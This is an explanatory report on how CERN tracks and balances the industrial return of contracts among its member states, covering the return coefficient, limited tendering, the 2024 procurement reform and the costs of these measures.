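# How CERN Balances Industrial Return Among Its Member States, and What It Costs

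## What industrial return is and why member states ask for it

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is the world's largest particle physics laboratory. It lies across the French-Swiss border near Geneva, where its engineers build and run machines that accelerate particles close to the speed of light and collide them. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to do research that none of them could afford alone. Today 25 member states fund it, with smaller contributions from associate members.

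Part of that money comes back as orders. CERN buys magnets, cables, servers, buildings, cleaning and much else, generally only from firms in the countries that fund it. A member state's industrial return is the value of the contracts that go to firms or production in that state. CERN tracks this for every member and gives firms from countries that receive less than their share certain advantages in its tenders, but it promises no country a particular amount.

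Member states ask for industrial return because they pay mainly in cash, which leaves the choice of supplier to CERN. If a state contributed equipment instead, its own factories could build it and the work would stay at home. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each state's contribution on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The Council, in which every state has one vote, can cap a state's percentage or make allowance for a low income per head. For 2026, CERN put the members' total at 1,232 million Swiss francs, including 252 million (20.4%) from Germany, 186 million (15.1%) from the United Kingdom, 160 million (13.0%) from France and 2 million (0.17%) from Estonia.

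### Why governments want contracts back

The government's *UK strategy for engagement with CERN* (2023) puts research first, then lists skills and contracts as goals in their own right. Ministers hoped that firms supplying CERN would build technical capability and then sell to customers elsewhere. George Freeman, the minister responsible, wrote that the UK's return on investment was "below where we would like it to be".

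Contracts also help a government defend the subscription at home. At a hearing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The UK and CERN* (2024), Tracey Crouch said that as a minister she had to apply a return on investment to all her spending, and asked for CERN's. Pippa Wells, a deputy director at CERN, could not give an exact figure and said it was hard to put a price on a research paper. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, complained that the UK pays about 15% of the budget but supplies about 7.5% of the staff. Research Professional News' *UK not seeing sufficient returns from £160 million annual investment in Cern* publicised the complaint. Contracts are probably so prominent in these arguments because their value is easier to total than that of other returns.

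A contract's effects on a firm beyond revenue are harder to establish. Horridge (2024), in *Doing Business with CERN*, cited a 2017 survey of 669 suppliers in 33 countries, in which 55% reported better technical knowledge in their field, 42% had developed new products and 62% used CERN as a marketing reference. Only 18% had found or opened a new market. *What is CERN?*, a summary by STFC, the research council that manages British membership, reports that 75% of British suppliers said their reputation had improved. These are self-reports from firms that already held contracts, with no comparison figures for firms that bid and lost. They support the idea that CERN is a demanding and useful customer, but they do not show how much a government gains when CERN steers a contract to a firm that would not otherwise have won it.

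Wells's more basic objection was that a focus on industrial procurement leaves out CERN's main product, scientific results. Christopher Hartley, who headed the department in charge of procurement, once sketched a broader measure that would score each country from 1 to 5 on procurement, knowledge transfer, staffing, and outreach and science. In the same slides, *Considerations on Holistic View of Return*, he conceded that the weight given to each kind of return is very subjective and differs greatly between member states.

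### How much money is at stake

CERN spent 633 million francs through procurement in 2025, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. That total includes utilities such as electricity, and purchases CERN makes with outside money, many of them for the experiments at its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Governments judge their return on a much smaller part. For 2023, Hartley counted 269 million francs in supply contracts, 134 million in industrial services and 78 million in utilities, out of a budget of about 1.2 billion. Supplies, the focus of nearly all the discussion, came to about 22% of the budget.

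Services and utilities matter less to the argument because local suppliers dominate them. Hartley told the MPs that CERN was extremely unlikely to persuade a British company to set up near Geneva to re-fence the site.

The 22% changes how the British complaint looks. If the return on supplies had been perfectly proportional in 2023, a country that paid 15% of the budget, or about 180 million francs, would have received about 15% of the supply contracts, or 40 million. That figure is slightly high, because some of the goods came from outside the membership and aren't counted. British firms received somewhat more than 22 million, twice the 11 million of 2021, so there was a real shortfall of a bit under half. But one MP at the hearing compared the 22 million with the whole subscription and got about a tenth. By that measure, a country far from Geneva would look badly treated even if its return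 on supplies were perfectly proportional.

### Who writes the rules

CERN can favour firms by country because it writes its own purchasing rules. In *Doing Business with CERN*, Guerri dall'Oro (2023) explained to Belgian firms that CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, so public international law governs it and it is not a legal entity under any national law. It may therefore set the internal rules it needs to function, including those for buying equipment and services. A firm with a grievance against a ministry, which buys under national law, can usually go to court, but CERN has immunity from national jurisdiction. Horridge (2023), in *CERN Civil Engineering Business Forum*, told construction firms that the last resort in a contract dispute is international arbitration.

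The Council adopts the rules by a two-thirds majority of all member states, so the governments that want a return also decide how CERN pursues it. One set of amendments grew out of talks among member-state delegates in December 2015 and March 2016, after which the Director-General set up a working group on improving the distribution of return (CERN, 2017). In June 2024 the Council unanimously approved another set. According to Hartley's *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*, these amendments doubled nearly all the financial thresholds and made it easier to reserve a tender for countries with low returns.

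For the year from March 2026, CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 full members as "poorly balanced" for supplies, meaning they are below CERN's target. Those 18 states have enough votes for a two-thirds majority and pay about 65% of the members' contributions, but they have not voted themselves guaranteed shares of contracts. A plausible reason is that each of them would also pay its part of any higher prices.

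### An advantage or a guarantee

An organisation funded by several states can meet their demand for industrial return in two basic ways. It can guarantee each country's industry a share of the work, as the European Space Agency (ESA) does under its rule of *juste retour*, or geographical return, by which contracts go to each country roughly in proportion to its contribution. Or it can run competitions that give firms from low-return countries an advantage, as CERN does. CERN may invite more of those firms to bid, let them match the lowest price under certain conditions, or limit a tender to supplies from their countries. If they still do not bid, or bid too high, the contract goes elsewhere.

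In 2024 an MP asked Hartley why CERN does not follow ESA's approach. He replied that it works very well for ESA, which relies on large prime contractors to share out the work on each mission, whereas CERN keeps that role and the engineering knowledge for itself. He also warned that procurement is always a balance of cost, schedule and quality, and that a buyer who introduces a return coefficient (a country's share of purchases relative to its share of contributions) may have to sacrifice one of the three. Hartley gave this as a reason to prefer CERN's system, but CERN also calculates a return coefficient and acts on it, so the warning applies to CERN too, though with less force.

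### The people and the procedures

CERN's Procurement Service runs the tenders, and technical staff write the specifications. In its strategy for 2025 to 2030, CERN gave the purchasing rules three aims: contracts must meet all of its requirements, overall costs must stay as low as possible, and the member states should have a good balance of industrial return.

The Finance Committee, which represents all the member states, examines the budget before the Council does and must approve the largest contracts. Cristina Lara, CERN's head of procurement, said the financial thresholds let member states oversee the most significant purchases. Delegates therefore see both how much a contract costs and which country gets it.

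Industrial Liaison Officers work for the member states and connect their firms with CERN. They pass on news of coming tenders, suggest suppliers to the Procurement Service and explain its procedures to companies unfamiliar with them. The British officer sits at the research council STFC and, as of 2024, had a weekly meeting with a member of Hartley's team. A good officer may matter a lot. An older ScienceNordic article quotes an observer who credited highly capable officers with larger shares of contracts for Sweden and Finland. That is one person's view, and a country that appoints an able officer may also have firms that are keener to win CERN contracts.

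*A Typical Tender Package* (Horridge, 2024) explains to industry the two main kinds of tender CERN uses. The price enquiry, for purchases up to 400,000 francs, has a single step, in which CERN sends a specification to a number of firms and compares the prices they send back. Above 50,000 francs, the liaison officers receive a copy so that they can alert firms in their own countries.

Larger purchases take two steps. CERN first conducts a market survey, in which it describes what it will need and asks firms about their technical and financial capacity. It then selects some of the qualifying firms and sends only those an invitation to tender, with the full specification and a bid form. A firm can therefore lose a large contract before quoting a price. The balance of return already plays a part at this stage, because CERN considers each country's coefficient when deciding how many of that country's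 firms to select. In 2025 CERN ran 191 price enquiries above 50,000 francs and issued 106 invitations to tender.

### What counts as efficiency

CERN aims for both low cost and balanced return, but does not say how much of one it would give up for the other. The effect of balancing on efficiency is therefore judged here by four things that can be checked: the price paid, the time to contract, the quality of what is delivered and the number of competing bids. The first three follow Hartley's criteria of cost, schedule and quality, and the fourth measures competition.

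The price CERN pays under a preference should be compared with what it would have paid in the same tender without one. For most supplies, that is the lowest compliant bid, meaning the cheapest one that meets all technical, financial and delivery requirements. If a favoured firm wins by matching that price, CERN pays nothing extra on that contract. It is harder to determine whether the other bidders would have quoted lower prices in a tender without the preference.

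Time to contract runs from the start of the procedure to the signature. Preferences can lengthen it directly, by adding rounds of offers to bidders, or indirectly, if finding firms in low-return countries takes months. However, much of the time is spent on steps that CERN would need anyway, and that time should not be attributed to industrial return.

Limiting a tender to certain countries reduces the number of potential bidders, while a liaison officer can increase it by bringing in a firm that had never considered CERN. Lara's *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules* includes two problems among CERN's weaknesses before the 2024 reform. Tenders limited to the countries with the lowest returns had led to less competition and potentially higher prices, and long procedures for fairly small contracts had coincided with a fall in the number of bids.

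Quality is the hardest of the four to observe. When CERN awards a contract to the lowest compliant bid, every bid still in the running has met the required standard, so a preference among them does not lower quality on paper. Any loss would appear later, in parts that fail their tests or arrive late, and by then it is difficult to say whether the firm that came second would have done better.

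## Calculating each country's return

Whether a bid gets an advantage in a CERN tender depends on the return coefficient of the country its supplies come from. CERN recalculates this number every year for each member and associate member. ESA also has a return coefficient, but uses it to enforce guaranteed shares.

The formula divides one percentage by another:

r = s / w

s is the country's share of the purchases that CERN counts, and w is its share of contributions to the budget, both over the preceding four calendar years. At r = 1, a country's share of the purchases equals its share of the contributions. For supplies, CERN labels a country well balanced if r is 1.0 or above and poorly balanced if it is lower. A status normally lasts from 1 March to the end of the following February, so the status that began in March 2026 is based on 2022 to 2025.

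CERN calculates each country's return from the payments it has made, not the contracts it has awarded (Lara, 2024, *Report on Procurement for 2023*). A large contract therefore doesn't improve a country's status until the first 1 March after CERN has paid some of the money. A payment made in 2025 stays in the calculation until February 2030.

In 2023, for example, British firms received a little over 22 million of the 269 million francs that CERN spent on supplies, so s was about 8.2%. The British share of contributions was 14.63% (CERN, 2023). Dividing s by that share gives a return of 0.56 for the year, or slightly more, because some of the 269 million went on goods from outside the membership. The official return covers four years and was lower, at 0.41 for 2019–2022 (Unnervik, 2023, *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022*) and 0.50 for 2020–2023 (CERN,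 *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*). The second period drops 2019 and adds 2023. If CERN spent similar amounts each year, the rise of 0.09 in the four-year average means that the return was about 0.36 higher in 2023 than in 2019, which puts the 2019 return at roughly 0.2.

### What CERN counts

CERN counts all its purchases except utilities, anything paid for with external funds, goods that originate outside the membership, and single orders below 2,000 francs. It divides these purchases into two groups and calculates a coefficient for each. One group is multi-year services that contractors perform continuously on the CERN site, such as cleaning and maintenance, and the other, "supplies", is everything else.

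*Group meeting (December 2023)* (Lara, 2023) defines supplies to include civil engineering, services performed away from the site, and services that need only occasional visits to it. Under this definition, a new office building and a consultant's report both count as supplies.

The exclusions matter more to some countries than others. Electricity is the largest utility, and between 1999 and 2024 nearly nine-tenths of CERN's orders for it, by value, went to French suppliers and almost all the rest to Swiss ones. Counting it would raise France's coefficient and lower those of other countries, probably including Switzerland, whose share of the electricity is smaller than its share of supplies. CERN's 2017 rules defined an overall coefficient that includes utilities, and CERN still reports one, but the preferences do not depend on it. The threshold for small orders matters much less. It was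 1,000 francs until June 2024, and Lara counted 3,340 orders between 1,000 and 2,000 francs in 2023, together worth 4.8 million francs, or just under 2% of that year's supplies.

Goods from non-member states count toward neither the total nor any country's share, so no member's coefficient falls when CERN buys an instrument made in the United States.

CERN assigns goods made within its membership to their country of origin, which is where the contractor or its subcontractors manufacture the supplies or carry out the last major transformation. The seller's address does not matter, so an oscilloscope made in Germany that CERN buys from a dealer in Geneva should count for Germany.

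On-site work needs a different rule, because counting it by where it is performed would assign all of it to France or Switzerland. CERN assigns it to the country where the firm is established, and the 2024 reform extended this rule to the firm's subcontractors.

### A lower target for services and a ceiling for Associates

The target for on-site services is 0.4 instead of 1.0. A higher target would probably have been unrealistic because local firms dominate this work. In 2019–2022, Switzerland's services coefficient was 9.89 and France's was 2.52. Multiplying these by the two countries' contributions shows that the host states supplied about 72% of on-site services while paying about 17% of the budget. The other countries together averaged about 0.34, so a target of 1.0 would have left nearly all of them permanently far below it.

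Associate Member States pay a reduced contribution and also face a ceiling. Unnervik said a country reaches it when CERN's spending on its staff and purchases from it add up to its contribution. CERN then stops placing orders there for the year. Croatia and Lithuania each contribute 1 million francs in 2026, so one mid-sized contract and a few salaries could reach the ceiling.

A country can reach its ceiling with a very low coefficient because the two measures have different scales. Lara reported that Ukraine and Pakistan had both reached their ceilings in 2024 and would get no new contracts that year, although Ukraine's coefficient for 2020–2023 was 0.27. Supplies came to 254 million francs in 2022, about a fifth of all contributions, so a coefficient of 1.0 corresponds to orders worth about a fifth of what a country pays, and 0.27 corresponds to about 6%. Staff costs probably made up much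 of the rest of Ukraine's total, though a burst of orders in a single year could also have brought it to the ceiling.

Before the 2024 reform, an Associate at its ceiling could be classed as poorly balanced even though CERN was unable to buy from it. CERN now treats such a country as well balanced, so "well balanced" no longer always means that a country has had its share of supplies. CERN listed Croatia, Lithuania and Ukraine as having reached their ceilings in 2025.

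### Why the average is always 1

Suppose n countries fund CERN. CERN counts only purchases that originate in those countries, so their shares of purchases add up to 1. Their shares of contributions also add up to 1. Now take any country i and multiply its coefficient by its contribution share:

wᵢ × rᵢ = wᵢ × (sᵢ / wᵢ) = sᵢ

Adding this up over all n countries gives

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

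The average coefficient, weighted by each country's contribution, equals 1.0 however CERN spends its money. If some countries are above 1.0, others must be below it, so all of them can reach 1.0 only if none exceeds it.

CERN's 2017 rules define the target for supplies as the mean return, and its *Selection and Adjudication Criteria* for 2024 use nearly the same words. "Poorly balanced" therefore means "below average", though most people would read it as a failure that good management could eliminate.

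Switzerland has by far the largest surplus. Its supplies coefficient for 2019–2022 was 5.06, and its share of contributions in 2022 was 3.84% (CERN, 2022). Multiplying the two gives 19.4% of all counted supplies. The other countries paid 96.16% of the budget and provided the remaining 80.6% of supplies, so their average coefficient was about 0.84 (0.806 / 0.9616). Excluding France as well lowers the average to 0.77.

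The table applies the same multiplication to seven countries. The coefficients are Unnervik's for 2019–2022 and the contribution shares are CERN's for 2022, so the implied shares are approximate.

| Country | Share of contributions (%) | Supplies coefficient | Implied share of supplies (%) | Surplus or deficit (points) | On-site services coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.84 | 5.06 | 19.4 | +15.6 | 9.89 |
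| France | 13.42 | 1.25 | 16.8 | +3.4 | 2.52 |
| Italy | 10.10 | 1.31 | 13.2 | +3.1 | 0.21 |
| Germany | 20.32 | 0.91 | 18.5 | −1.8 | 0.12 |
| Spain | 7.25 | 0.71 | 5.1 | −2.1 | 1.33 |
| United Kingdom | 14.20 | 0.41 | 5.8 | −8.4 | 0.44 |
| Israel | 1.95 | 0.21 | 0.4 | −1.5 | none given |

The countries' implied shares add up to about 99%, which is as close to 100% as one could expect when one year's contribution shares are used for all four years.

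Israel had the lowest coefficient, but Britain had a much larger deficit in money. At the 2022 level of spending, Britain's deficit was about 21 million francs a year and Israel's was about 4 million. Germany's coefficient looks respectable, but its deficit was also larger than Israel's. The difference between s and w is a better measure of how much work a country's industry is missing, because the ratio leaves out the size of the country.

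The Swiss surplus is also large in absolute terms. Switzerland's fifth of 2022 supplies was worth a little under 50 million francs, and the country paid in about 46 million. If the Associates' ceiling applied to Switzerland, supplies alone would use up all or nearly all of it.

### How quickly the figures move

A small amount of spending can greatly change a small contributor's coefficient. India's rose from 0.17 to 0.39 in one year, and Unnervik gave a figure of 0.91 for 2022 alone. India paid 1.40% of contributions. If CERN spent 254 million francs on supplies in each of the four years, a proportional share for India would have been about 14 million over the whole period. The rise of 0.22 then corresponds to about 3 million, which could be a single contract. The same rise for the UK would have required about 32 million.

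Estonia is a more extreme case. Its return rose from below 0.4 to 1.02 in the same year, which takes roughly 700,000 francs of orders at its contribution share of 0.11%.

Coefficients can fall just as fast when a good year leaves the four-year window. Romania dropped from 0.74 for 2019–2022 to 0.35 for 2020–2023, and Sweden from 0.61 to 0.36. The most likely cause is that a few large payments in 2019 no longer counted, since neither country's industry could have become half as competitive in a year.

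The larger changes since then are less likely to be noise. Austria (1.31) and Hungary (1.41) had some of the highest coefficients in 2019–2022, but CERN now lists both as poorly balanced for supplies. Austria is also among the 12 countries eligible for tenders limited to those with the lowest coefficients. Bulgaria has moved from 0.25 to well balanced, and Spain and the Czech Republic have also changed category.

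For the year from March 2026, seven full members are well balanced for supplies: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Five Associates are also well balanced, some only because they have reached their ceilings. Germany and the UK are among the 18 full members that are poorly balanced. On the services list, Denmark, France, Slovakia, Spain and Switzerland are well balanced. That list also puts the UK and Lithuania in both the well balanced and poorly balanced groups, presumably by mistake.

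In 2019–2022 the number of full members below 1.0 was also 18, out of 23 at the time. The proof above is a reason not to judge CERN's progress since then by this unchanged count, since some countries must always be below average, but CERN can change how far below they are.

CERN calls a country "very poorly balanced" if its return is below 0.4, a category that its procurement rules do not define. It aimed to have no more than three such countries by the end of 2025. There were nine in the period before 2019–2022, then five. In 2025 there were two, Norway and Israel, and CERN reported that it had met the goal for the second year running.

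That is real progress for the countries with the lowest returns, though some of it may be luck, because a small country can cross 0.4 with little extra money in orders. The British improvement from 0.41 to 0.50 is better evidence of a change in buying patterns, because it took about 13 million francs of extra orders over four years.

### What the coefficient leaves out

Country of origin is a better test than the seller's address, but it reflects only where the last major transformation took place. If a firm in Portugal builds power supplies from Chinese components, the whole price counts for Portugal. Ownership does not affect the calculation either, so an American-owned factory in Spain counts as Spanish, and a British company that manufactures in Poland raises Poland's coefficient. This may satisfy a minister who cares mainly about jobs, but perhaps not one who wants domestic companies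 to gain technical knowledge.

*The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement* (Streicher and Gabelberger, 2025), a study CERN commissioned from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, estimates how much of the benefit travels abroad in this way. Streicher and Gabelberger used a model built on statistics of what each industry in each country buys from the others to estimate where the value added from CERN's orders between 1999 and 2024 arises. Value added is the part of a firm's sales left after it has paid its suppliers, and it goes on wages, depreciation and profit.

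Firms from countries with no formal status at CERN received about 2% of the contracts. Those countries received about 13% of the value added, counting suppliers' suppliers and the replacement of worn-out equipment. China won almost no contracts directly, but its share of the value added rose from 0.5% to 5% over the period.

Following the supply chain also changes the ranking of member states. Swiss firms won 25.3% of the contracts, but Switzerland got 16.5% of the value added, while Germany's share rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. Some of the Swiss surplus that other governments resent therefore probably goes to firms in their own countries. Even so, Switzerland paid only 3.6% of contributions over those years, and no plausible correction to the model would close that gap.

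These percentages are not comparable with CERN's coefficients because Streicher and Gabelberger sorted orders by the supplier's nationality and included services, utilities and the experiments' own purchases. They also assumed that a firm filling a CERN order buys its inputs the way its industry does on average, and they grouped purchases so coarsely that spacecraft and bicycles fall into one class. These simplifications are probably good enough for standard electronics, but they are a guess for a superconducting magnet that only a few firms can make.

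The coefficient counts only purchases, so it leaves out salaries, the training of students and technicians, and equipment that a country's institutes build and contribute in kind. For Associates, salaries do count towards the ceiling.

In a study of its social and economic effects, CERN (2026) tried to measure some of this, including the higher wages its former staff and students earn, the benefits to suppliers, and the policy documents that cite its research. AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* reports more than 160,000 scientific and technical publications from 1989 to 2024. It says some effects can be traced directly to CERN, while others develop through wider networks of companies, institutions and former staff. A return coefficient would require dividing these wider effects among 25 countries, which would be very hard.

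### CERN's case for a wider measure

Hartley's "holistic" view of return was partly a response to these gaps. CERN already reports on outreach, school visits, collaborations, staff numbers and technology transfer, but Hartley said these reports focus less on economics, so discussion keeps returning to the coefficient for supplies. He also argued that a contract's effect depends on its level of technology, which a total in francs does not reflect. He thought the member states should study the effects on their own economies, since CERN could do only part of that work centrally.

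His example of a combined chart had five axes: the coefficients for supplies and services, the number of a country's firms in CERN's supplier database, the number that CERN invited to tender, and the number that replied. The last three are less ambitious than a score for science or outreach but probably more useful, because a coefficient of 0.4 doesn't show whether CERN never contacted a country's firms or contacted dozens that did not answer. CERN should search harder in the first case, and the country's liaison officer should address the second.

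There is also a good argument for the wider view in the arithmetic. Contracts are a fixed pot, so one country's gain is another's loss. A published result is not used up when a second country reads it, and every member could do well on that measure at once. (Staff posts are more like contracts, as their number is limited.)

CERN has an interest in this argument, since a narrow measure puts 18 of its 25 members below par every year, though the argument may still be right. Hartley offered the wider measure as a form of reporting, and it would be hard to use for anything more. CERN tells bidders during a tender which countries are poorly balanced, and that status can decide who wins. CERN can determine it from a ratio of two recorded sums. A wider score would depend on how many points a school visit is worth, and every country just above the line would have a reason to dispute the weights.

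## Deciding which firms to invite

A country's coefficient first matters when CERN decides which firms may bid. CERN's tenders are normally selective, so only the firms it invites can bid, whereas any firm can bid in an open tender. CERN made selective tendering a principle in its 2017 rules and still follows it.

For a large purchase, the buyers draw up a list of potential bidders. Under the 2017 rules, the list includes firms that liaison officers suggest, firms that have written to CERN about similar contracts, and names from the technical staff and the supplier database. CERN sends the market survey to every firm on the list and to any other firm that a liaison officer proposes before the invitations go out. The database now holds more than 25,000 active suppliers, and CERN classes about a tenth of them as registered but not yet contacted.

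CERN then chooses among the firms that reply. *Typical Tender Process* (2024), which CERN wrote for industry, gives three criteria. A firm must have the technical and financial capacity for the job, and CERN considers any past experience it has had with the firm. The third criterion is the number of firms from each country, which depends on the country's contribution, its coefficient and the estimated size of the contract.

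CERN gives no formula for combining these factors, so a firm that isn't invited cannot easily tell whether its country was the reason. Presumably a large contributor gets more places than a small one, a low coefficient adds places, and a bigger contract makes the list longer. The 2017 rules set the usual maximum at five firms for a price enquiry, ten for an invitation to tender of up to 750,000 francs, and 15 above that. *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules* (Lara, 2023) listed these maximums among the details to remove.

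Most firms that receive a market survey drop out on their own. CERN's *IPT-PI Group meeting* (2024) reports that from 2018 to 2023, CERN sent each survey to 41 firms on average. About 62% did not reply and 10% declined, which left 11. CERN then invited about seven firms to each tender. Some of the others presumably failed to qualify, so CERN probably left out only a few to improve the balance.

Short lists also spare firms unpaid work. When CERN wanted architects for a new building, 32 firms answered the market survey, CERN selected 15, and 12 submitted bids. The five firms ranked second to sixth were due 40,000 francs each for their design work, and the six below them were due nothing. In *Proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules*, Unnervik (2023) suggested inviting only eight firms for the next building.

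### How a limited tender works

Limited tendering is a stronger measure. CERN accepts only supplies or services that originate in the countries with the lowest return coefficients. It does not expect to use this procedure for on-site services.

CERN lists the 12 eligible countries once a year. The list for the year from March 2026 contains Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Greece, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Brazil and Ireland joined too recently to have a four-year coefficient, but CERN includes them. An Associate leaves the list when it reaches its ceiling, and the country with the next lowest coefficient takes its place. CERN therefore encloses a copy of the current list with each tender, and that copy applies until the award.

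CERN may limit a tender only when it expects enough competition, which as a guideline means at least four potential bidders for a price enquiry and six for an invitation to tender. The market survey does not normally mention the restriction, so a German firm can fill in the questionnaire, qualify, and then receive no invitation.

Bids must then pass a test of origin, which CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria in Case of Limited Tendering Procedure* (2024) sets at 60% or more of the supply coming from one or more of the listed countries. The lowest compliant bid that passes wins. Shares from different listed countries add up, so a Swedish firm that makes 40% of a product at home and 20% in Norway qualifies even if the rest comes from Germany or Switzerland. In 2023 CERN still taught its staff to look for firms established in the low-return countries, even though the return coefficient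 depends on where the goods are made.

If CERN can divide the purchase into at least two contracts, it normally runs two tenders in parallel after a single market survey. One is limited, and the other is open to supplies from all member states. CERN also invites the firms in the limited tender to the open one. In each tender, it asks bidders for an optional price on the other's quantities, so that it can buy everything through one tender if the other is too expensive.

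CERN then compares the best bids from the two tenders. It drops the dearer one if the difference is more than:

- 20%, for a contract of up to 500,000 francs
- 15%, for a contract between 500,000 and 1 million francs
- 10%, for a contract above 1 million francs

Suppose CERN needs 200 power supplies and puts 100 in an open tender and 100 in a limited one, and the best open bid is 400,000 francs. If the best limited bid is 470,000, or 17.5% higher, CERN can sign both contracts for a total of 870,000, about 9% more than if both halves had cost 400,000. If the best limited bid is 490,000, or 22.5% higher, CERN drops it and can use the option to buy all 200 from the winner of the open tender.

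These limits protect CERN only when it runs a parallel tender. If it cannot divide the purchase, it has no open price for comparison and depends on competition among the few firms it invited. Dividing an order can also raise both prices, because each supplier makes fewer units, and CERN could not detect that increase by comparing one price with the other.

### From a fixed line to a ranking

Before June 2024, CERN could reserve tenders only for firms from countries with a coefficient below 0.4. This caused what Lara called a "yo-yo effect". Once new orders lifted a country above 0.4, CERN could no longer reserve tenders for its firms. The coefficient could then fall again as the payments for those orders left the four-year window.

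The old rule could also act too late. From March 2023, Romania's firms could not take part in limited tenders because its coefficient was still well above the line. It then fell to 0.35. The head of procurement, Lara Arnaud (2023), had noted that CERN still needed to place 1 million francs of orders in Romania to keep it above 0.4. CERN apparently expected the drop but could not yet use its main tool against it. Greece needed 500,000 francs of orders and finished at 0.47, while Israel needed 3.3 million and finished at 0.31.

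The fixed line also shut out the UK, which despite its large deficit in money was just above the limit at 0.41.

Limited tendering also became harder to use as returns improved, because CERN had fewer countries to choose from. For most products, it would struggle to find four qualified makers in Norway and Israel, the two countries whose returns were still below 0.4 in 2025.

In March 2023, Unnervik first suggested raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. This would have added 4, 8 or 11 countries to the five then below 0.4, but the yo-yo effect would have continued at the higher threshold. By October, Lara was instead proposing to use the 12 lowest countries, with a single price limit of 30% and a cap of 20% on the share of tenders that CERN could limit. The final version is stricter on price but slightly looser on the share of tenders, as CERN expects to limit no more than 25%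 of them, or 15% by value.

The ranking still has a cutoff between the 12th and 13th countries. On the first list under the new rule, the 12th country had a coefficient of 0.53. Greece stayed eligible at 0.47, and the UK became eligible at 0.50. Only seven of the 13 countries on that list (the 12 plus Brazil) are also on the 2026 list, so countries still move in and out. But a country's coefficient can now rise well above 0.4 before the country loses the advantage.

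### How often CERN limits a tender

CERN used the procedure little before the reform. The table uses Lara's October 2023 counts for 2018 to 2022 and Lara's March 2024 full-year figures for 2023.

| Year | Limited price enquiries | All price enquiries | Limited invitations to tender | All invitations to tender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 180 | 0 | 80 |
| 2019 | 4 | 107 | 0 | 82 |
| 2020 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 62 |
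| 2021 | 4 | 90 | 1 | 76 |
| 2022 | 14 | 150 | 3 | 78 |
| 2023 | 8 | 133 | 3 | 126 |

Some figures in other CERN documents differ from those in the table. For 2022, Unnervik reported 16 limited tenders, including two for servers and disk storage, while the table has 17. The 2024 slides on response rates give 190 price enquiries for 2021 instead of 90. The lower figure is more likely, because CERN invited 999 firms that year, which would be about 11 per enquiry, close to the average in other years.

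Over the six years, CERN limited 4% of its price enquiries and 1.4% of its invitations to tender. Limited price enquiries fell from 14 in 2022 to 8 in 2023, while the number of countries below 0.4 fell from nine to five. Two years are too few to prove a connection, but the fall in limited enquiries fits Lara's complaint that CERN was running out of eligible countries.

CERN's annual report for 2025 doesn't count limited price enquiries and invitations to tender separately, so it doesn't show whether the reform has increased their use. If CERN had limited a quarter of each, it would have issued about 48 limited price enquiries and 26 limited invitations to tender.

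At least one recent limited tender looks large. *Provision of Remote Agile Application Development Services*, a 2026 CERN market survey, covers software work that about 100 contractors now do. Its reference ends in "LT", the suffix CERN uses for limited tenders. Remote software development suits limited tendering because firms can do it from almost anywhere. In 2024 CERN signed five contracts of this kind, worth up to 15 million francs over five years, with firms in Belgium, Greece, India, Portugal and Spain.

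A limited price enquiry can barely change a large contributor's coefficient. An order of 400,000 francs, the maximum for a price enquiry, would raise the British coefficient by about 0.003. Greece needed only slightly more than 400,000 francs in orders to cross the old threshold. The ILO Forum's *Best practices ideas for improvement of industrial return*, a 2018 draft by the joint body of Industrial Liaison Officers, noted that limited tendering works especially well for countries with small contributions.

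### Too few bidders

Unnervik called limited tendering a powerful tool but said it carried the same two risks that Lara named, weak competition and high prices. The response rates support the concern about competition. Between 2018 and 2023, 33% of the firms that CERN invited to price enquiries declined and 30% did not answer, so only 37% sent a bid. CERN usually invited ten or more firms and got about four bids.

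If CERN invited only four firms, and each had a 37% chance of bidding independently of the others, it would have about a 16% chance of receiving no bids (0.63⁴) and about a 37% chance of receiving exactly one (4 × 0.37 × 0.63³). CERN would therefore have no competition in slightly more than half of such enquiries.

The minimum of six firms for an invitation to tender is much safer. Those firms have already answered a market survey, and about 55% of them go on to bid, so the chance of getting at most one bid is about 7%. Both estimates are rough. The risk would be higher if firms all declined for the same reason, such as a difficult specification, and lower if buyers checked that firms were interested before counting them as potential bidders. Still, four looks like a weak minimum for price enquiries, particularly since the 2024 reform doubled their maximum value.

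Limiting a tender could raise prices even when several firms bid. CERN tells bidders that a tender is limited, so they know that many of their usual competitors are absent and may quote higher prices. Economists have studied this effect in tenders that other public buyers reserve for certain firms.

Limited tendering also does little to change how CERN's technical staff find suppliers. The ILO Forum complained that many of them kept private databases or used suppliers they already knew, often local ones. They can suggest firms for large tenders and have more freedom with small orders, because the Procurement Service handles price enquiries only from 10,000 francs upwards. In 2022, 90% of the orders Lara listed were below that value, and they accounted for 29 million of the 174 million francs in total. An engineer who needs a part this week has good reason to call a supplier in Geneva, but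 many such orders together favour the host states.

### Finding new firms without closing the tender

CERN can also help firms from low-return countries by making it easier for them to bid, without excluding other firms. The ILO Forum recommended company visits as the best way for technical staff to judge an unfamiliar supplier. It wanted CERN to give priority to firms in low-return countries and to share the visit reports between departments, because one department's report can be enough for another to invite the firm.

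It also recommended information days before complex tenders. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that supplies Europe's part of the ITER fusion reactor, already held them. The buyer explains what it needs while it can still change the tender documents, and learns early if few firms are interested. Firms get time to find partners and decide whether a bid is worth the effort.

In 2025 CERN held thematic days on cooling and ventilation, power supply equipment and precision machining, and webinars linked to market surveys for radiofrequency systems and occupational medicine. It says its webinars draw much larger audiences than visits to individual countries. Larger audiences are weak evidence of success, because a firm that watches a webinar may never bid.

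The share of firms that did not reply to CERN's price enquiries rose from 23% in 2018 to 36% in 2022, then fell to 32% in 2023. Liaison officers told CERN that some invitations went to a generic address or the wrong person, and that some firms had not heard of CERN's needs before the invitation arrived. CERN could fix both problems cheaply, and they are probably worse in countries where it has few regular suppliers.

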